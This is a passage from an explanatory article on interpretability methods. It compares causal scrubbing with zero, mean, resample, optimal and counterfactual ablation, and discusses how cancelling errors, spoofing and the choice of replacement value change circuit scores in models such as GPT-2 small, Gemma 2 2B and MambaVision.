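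An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and copies a value from wherever they match. In the usual account of induction heads, the queries and values come directly from the token encodings, and the keys come from the copying head in the earlier layer. Testing these claims separately restored 51% of the gap for queries, 79% for keys and 90% for values, but testing them together restored only 35%.

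The researchers refined the hypothesis by letting the heads match up to three consecutive tokens and by including other first-layer heads, some of which attend to earlier copies of the current token. One refined version restored 91%, and a more specific one restored 86%. The simple account of induction heads therefore described the outline of this model's mechanism fairly well but left out much of the information that determines where the heads attend.

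It is harder to say how good 86% is. A team member later commented under *Causal Scrubbing* that they did not really know what such numbers meant. The disappointing scores were part of why the team abandoned interpretability research a few months later.

### Errors that cancel

A high score can also be misleading. A hypothesis implies that the permitted swaps will leave the average loss unchanged, but the loss can stay unchanged even when the hypothesis is false.

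*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* examines this with small artificial programs whose workings the experimenters knew in advance. The method did well in a simple case, a program that adds four digits in a fixed order. The experimenters tried all 24 hypotheses about the order, and the loss was higher for hypotheses that had more of the additions wrong.

Another program adds up a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and then mistakenly adds 2. Its error is therefore always 2. The false hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter, which permits swapping it with the last number of another list. Half the time the number stays the same and so does the error. A quarter of the time a 1 becomes a −1, which cancels the mistake and brings the error to 0. In the remaining quarter a −1 becomes a 1, and the error rises to 4. The average is

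$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 4 = 2$$

Shuffled answers give an error of 6, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. The post recommends looking at individual inputs, which would have exposed the problem. Squared error would have exposed it too, since the average rises from 4 to 6. Such cancellation is more likely when the intact model performs poorly, because the swaps then have more room to improve some answers while worsening others.

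A feature that only correlates with the right one can also score well. In the bracket study, the researchers first tested a hypothesis in which two of the heads checked only for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. It recovered 88%, and that score did not reveal that the heads also check the first bracket. Adding this check raised the score to 93%.

Cancellation is also a problem for zero and mean ablation when a researcher ablates everything outside a proposed circuit. Suppose two components outside the circuit add 3 and −3 to the correct token's logit. Zeroing both leaves the logit unchanged, apart from any effects on other components, so neither seems necessary, even though zeroing only one would shift the logit by 3. A search through a large network can find many sets of components that cancel like this and so produce a small circuit that reproduces the behaviour without explaining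 it.

A recent proposal is to ablate only some of the excluded components at a time, chosen at random or adversarially. In the adversarial version, the researcher fixes the circuit and an optimiser looks for the subset of excluded components whose ablation raises the loss most. The optimiser has to use the same subset for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could exploit noise on each input and break even a faithful circuit. Chan and colleagues suggest something similar for causal scrubbing, where an adversary would add detail to a hypothesis wherever this changes the scrubbed model's behaviour most.

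The adversarial test may be too strict for networks with counterweights, which are later units that oppose a component's signal. If two components cancel on every input, leaving both out of the circuit may be a reasonable simplification, but the optimiser can still ablate one and keep the other. A researcher would then have to decide whether the explanation should include a pair with no net effect on the behaviour.

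## How much does the choice of ablation change the results?

Zero, mean and resample ablation delete the same information and differ only in spoofing, the harm done by the replacement value itself. Li and Janson use optimal ablation, which replaces the value with the least harmful constant, as a baseline. They attribute any extra damage the other methods do to the same component to spoofing.

### The least harmful constant

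Let $g(a)$ be the average loss over a task's inputs when the component always outputs $a$. The optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\, g(a)$$

No replacement chosen independently of the input can give a lower loss than $a^*$, the value that minimizes $g$. Zero ablation gives a loss of $g(0)$ and mean ablation gives $g(\bar{a})$, both of which are at least $g(a^*)$. Resample ablation averages $g$ over randomly drawn values, and since each draw gives a loss of at least $g(a^*)$, the average does too.

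In the earlier example with 100 and 102, $g(a) = (a-101)^2 + 1$. The minimum is 1, at $a = 101$, so the optimal constant here is the mean. No formula gives the optimum in a deep network, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. Their figures are for the best constant they found, which may not be the optimum.

The proof fails if the replacement depends on the input, as it does in counterfactual ablation. This method replaces the component's activation with its activation on a matched input that differs only in the information under study. For an IOI prompt about Mary and John, the matched input is the same sentence with random, distinct names. The replacement fits the rest of the sentence, so later layers receive fewer contradictory signals. However, it can leak information about the original prompt, and researchers have to design matched inputs for every new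 task.

### Six replacements on one task

Li and Janson ablated each attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 small separately on the IOI task, using six kinds of replacement. The middle column below shows the optimal gap divided by each method's own gap, for the median component. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the components matches the ranking from counterfactual ablation, where 1 means the same order.

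| Replacement | Optimal gap as a share of this gap | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual inputs | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, replacing its output with zero did nine times as much damage as replacing it with the best constant, although both removed the same information. About 89% of the damage from zeroing was therefore due to spoofing. Mean ablation did less damage than zeroing, but two thirds of that damage was also due to spoofing.

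Optimal ablation has the smallest gap among the input-independent methods by construction, so its small gap is not evidence that it measures importance better. The rank correlations are more informative because they could have come out differently. They suggest that zeroing changes which components look important as well as how important they look. However, counterfactual ablation is an imperfect standard for comparison. Li and Janson consider it the best of the earlier measures of deletion, but point out that it may leave useful information in place.

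The optimal constant may itself be off-distribution, since the search isn't restricted to vectors near natural activations. It could lower the loss through a hidden pathway of the kind Grant and colleagues describe. Li and Janson expect the best constant to signal something like a lack of information, but concede that some spoofing can remain if every possible value conveys some information to later layers.

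Li and Janson's second experiment concerns where a model stores facts. Causal tracing, a technique from 2022, disrupts the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restores some of the original activations and measures how much of the lost probability of "Paris" returns. The original technique adds random noise to the subject's token encodings, but they used an optimal constant instead.

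In GPT-2 XL, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the probability with the constant, while no five-layer window recovered more than 20.2% with noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered more with noise, averaging 7.0% compared with 1.7% for the constant. Recovery was therefore concentrated in a few layers with the constant but spread over many with noise. Noise also leaves part of the subject readable. It lowered the correct answer's average probability from 30.6% to 12.3%, while the constant lowered it to 8.7%.

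### Ablating whole circuits

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports a more reassuring result from six tasks, including addition, IOI and multiple-choice science questions, in five open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each example, Li and Subramani used an attribution method to estimate how much each component mattered. A task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. They built one set of circuits from attention heads and MLP blocks and another from individual MLP neurons, using two attribution methods for each.

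The researchers then zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, zeroing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit did, depending on the attribution method. For neuron circuits, the difference was 29.4 or 26.8 points. They concluded that neuron circuits are specific to their tasks, while circuits of heads and MLP blocks are not.

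To check whether the zeros had produced this pattern, Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with mean ablation, averaging activations at each token position over altered prompts with different correct answers. The differences became 1.6 and 6.9 points for circuits of heads and MLP blocks, and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neuron circuits, so both conclusions held. Accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP blocks, and at 0.86 and 0.80 for neuron circuits. Individual results changed more than the averages. In the base version of Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, one neuron figure rose from 17.9 to 29.3 points.

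This does not contradict the ninefold difference in GPT-2 small, because a correlation ignores scale. If mean ablation lowered scores by 5, 10 and 15 points on three tasks and zero ablation lowered them by 15, 30 and 45, the correlation would be perfect. Scale can't be the whole explanation, though, because the average damage was also similar in Li and Subramani's study. The choice of measure matters too, because they used accuracy, which changes only when the model's top answer changes, while the loss in the GPT-2 experiment changes with every shift in the predicted probabilities.

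The number of components ablated probably matters as well. In Gemma 2 2B, one attribution method included 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks in the typical circuit for a single example. Removing that many blocks is likely to ruin the answers no matter what replaces the blocks, and accuracy cannot fall below zero. A single head in GPT-2 small often carries little information about the task, so spoofing can easily account for most of its gap. But the evidence on size is mixed. When Li and Subramani used stricter rules that left fewer neurons in each circuit, the correlation between zero and mean ablation rose to between 0.91 and 0.98.

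### A head that mattered only when zeroed

In an independent researcher's experiment on Gemma 2 2B, zero ablation and mean ablation of the same head had opposite effects. The researcher trained a network to split the residual stream after one layer into sparse features, and found a feature that responds to the second occurrence of a recent word or phrase. On 2,000 sequences in which a token A is followed by B and later appears again, zeroing one head in that layer reduced the feature's activation by 57%, but replacing the head's output with its mean increased it by 7%.

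The researcher had drafted a claim that this head drives the feature, but removed it. They attributed the 57% drop to the zero being off-distribution.

Another possible explanation is the choice of reference inputs. The researcher averaged over the same 2,000 sequences, all of which contain a repetition. If the head signals that a token has appeared before, its average output contains that signal too. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem with their three-name sentences.

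Suppose the head adds 4 to the feature on half of the sequences and 6 on the other half. Zeroing the head lowers the feature's average activation by 5. Mean ablation replaces the head's contribution with 5 on every sequence, so the average doesn't change. Mean ablation would also leave the average unchanged for any other head whose effect on the feature is linear, however large that effect is. Only normalisation and the layer's MLP block come between these heads and the feature, so the effect may be roughly linear. Consistent with this, mean ablation of any head in the layer changed the feature by no more than about 14%.

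Some evidence also supports the researcher's reading. The published code inserts the same average vector at every token position. If the researcher also averaged over all positions, the random text at the start of each sequence would have diluted a signal that occurs only at the end. Mean ablation should then have lowered the feature's activation if the head was driving it. A second feature in this set-up fell by about 30% under both zero and mean ablation of another head, so the method could detect other effects.

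Replacing the head's output with its average over sequences without a repetition would help show what caused the feature's 57% drop. The researcher already had matched control sequences from an earlier step that could supply this average. If the feature still fell sharply, the head probably does carry the repetition signal. If it didn't, the zero itself would be the likelier cause.

### When zero did less damage than the mean

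Some older results favour zero ablation. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) compared zero and mean ablation in convolutional networks trained to classify small images. They ablated more and more feature maps, each of which holds one unit's responses across the whole image. Zero ablation did significantly less damage than mean ablation, so they used it in all their other experiments.

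These networks used ReLU, so zero can be a unit's usual output. Suppose a unit outputs 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest. Its mean is 1, a value it never takes. If a later unit simply added this output to its other inputs, replacing the output with its mean would still be slightly better than replacing it with zero, with an average squared error of 9 instead of 10. The advantage Morcos and colleagues found for zero must therefore come from non-linear processing in later layers. One possibility is that many units held slightly above zero act as weak evidence for many patterns at once.

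*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) found that no ablation method always disrupted transformers the least. The researchers ablated randomly chosen individual numbers inside the attention heads of two text generators, a model that fills in masked words, and an image classifier. Besides the usual replacements, they tried replacing each number with its most common value, which they call peak ablation.

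Ablating half of the numbers lowered Mistral 7B's next-token accuracy from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak ablation, 49.7% with mean ablation and 48.0% with zero ablation. The three methods performed almost equally well in the image classifier. In the masked-word model, zero ablation gave better accuracy than mean or peak ablation when 90% of the numbers were ablated. Pochinkov and colleagues explain the similar results by noting that most of these numbers are spread evenly around zero, so their mean is close to zero.

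Resampling usually did much worse, with accuracy between 17.9% and 27.0% in Mistral 7B. But the replacement activations came from random characters, random tokens or model-written text, or, for the image classifier, from random pixels. Ordinary resample ablation takes them from other natural inputs, so these figures are weak evidence of how well it performs.

### Different scores for the same circuit

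The choice of replacement also affects how well a proposed circuit appears to explain a behaviour. Li and Janson searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, ablating everything outside each circuit. Among circuits with 1,000 edges (connections between components), the gap between the best circuit and the full model was 32% smaller under optimal ablation than under counterfactual ablation, 62% smaller than under mean ablation, and 88% smaller than under resample ablation.

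The choice of ablation also changed how the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand compared with other circuits. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a gap only 29% lower than the hand-made circuit's. Under the other three methods, an automated search found circuits with fewer edges and gaps 84% to 85% lower. Li and Janson infer that the hand-made circuit contains most of the important parts and that the other methods penalise it for spoofing. However, the optimal constants depend on the circuit, and fitting them may partly make up for whatever a circuit lacks, which could make a mediocre circuit look closer to the best one.

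Miller and colleagues examined such scores for the IOI circuit and two other published circuits, concentrating on mean and resample ablation. For IOI they used the score from the original study:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{F_{\text{correct}} - F_{\text{incorrect}}}{M_{\text{correct}} - M_{\text{incorrect}}}$$

Here $F$ gives the logits of the two names in the ablated model, and $M$ gives them in the intact one. If the correct name's logit is higher by 3.0 in the intact model and by 2.4 in the ablated one, the circuit scores 80%. Small, reasonable-looking changes to the method often changed the scores significantly. Seven earlier circuit studies had each used a different combination of methods, so their scores are hard to compare.

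The results depend on more than the replacement value. Wang and colleagues defined their circuit by its edges but tested it by replacing the outputs of whole components. Replacing an output affects every later component that reads it, while replacing an edge affects only one. Researchers can also run the model on an altered prompt and restore the original activations inside the circuit, instead of ablating everything outside it. The two tests are not equivalent, because restoring activations lets information from the original prompt leave the circuit and reach the answer through components outside it.

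The score can also hide differences between mean and resample ablation. The formula above uses only the logits for Mary and John, so the score doesn't change if resampling raises a third name's logit. That rise does increase Li and Janson's loss, which may be part of the reason resampling did so badly in their circuit search.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task a circuit has to perform. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) give a practical example in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*. They wanted to turn circuits into small models that run on their own, and they report that deleting everything outside a circuit found by a standard automated search has disastrous results. Deleting a component is the same as zeroing it, but a standard search often replaces the activations outside the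 circuit with activations from other prompts, which still supply whatever all the prompts have in common.

García-Carrasco and colleagues select components using the same replacement that the finished model will have. With zero ablation, they delete the rejected components, and with mean ablation, they replace each one with a fixed vector. The resulting models had up to 82.77% fewer parameters.

### Damage from any change of the same size

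All these comparisons change the size of the disturbance along with its content. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tried to separate size from content. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process the parts of an image in sequence. If a block outputs $x$ and its average output is $\bar{x}$, mean ablation adds $\bar{x} - x$ to the residual stream. The control adds the same numbers in a shuffled order, so the change has the same length and enters at the same place but no longer matches what the block computed.

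On 50,000 images, the most damaging mean ablation of a single block in the smallest model lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, and the shuffled version lowered it by 1.29 on average. Across all 12 blocks, the accuracy losses from the real and shuffled versions differed by an average of 0.016 points. The test could detect larger differences, since in DeiT-Small, a classifier with attention blocks only, the two losses differed by up to 8.7 points in one layer.

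Kousar and Zia conclude that damage from ablating one MambaVision block mostly shows how sensitive the network is to any change at that point. This is plausible, but their control leaves the block's output in place and adds noise made by shuffling, so the equal damage may mean that losing the information does about as much harm as adding the noise. Shuffling can also do unusual harm by moving large values to places that normally hold small ones. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, it caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. For MambaVision, however, a second control that flipped signs at random and left each number in its place gave nearly the same result as shuffling.

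The blocks' content mattered much more when the researchers removed several at once. Mean-ablating all six attention blocks in the smallest model lowered the score by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the blocks' individual effects. The harsher of two shuffled controls lowered it by 7.8 points.

Resample ablation ranked the 12 blocks almost exactly as mean ablation did, with a correlation of 0.96, but did significantly more damage in seven of them. Kousar and Zia attribute this to the size of the change, because swapping in another image's activation moves the activation about $\sqrt{2}$ times as far as replacing it with the mean. They did not test zero ablation, but the same reasoning applies. Zeroing also removes the block's average output, so it is a much bigger change than mean ablation when that average is large. A shuffled control of the same length would help to show how much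 of the extra damage is due to size alone.
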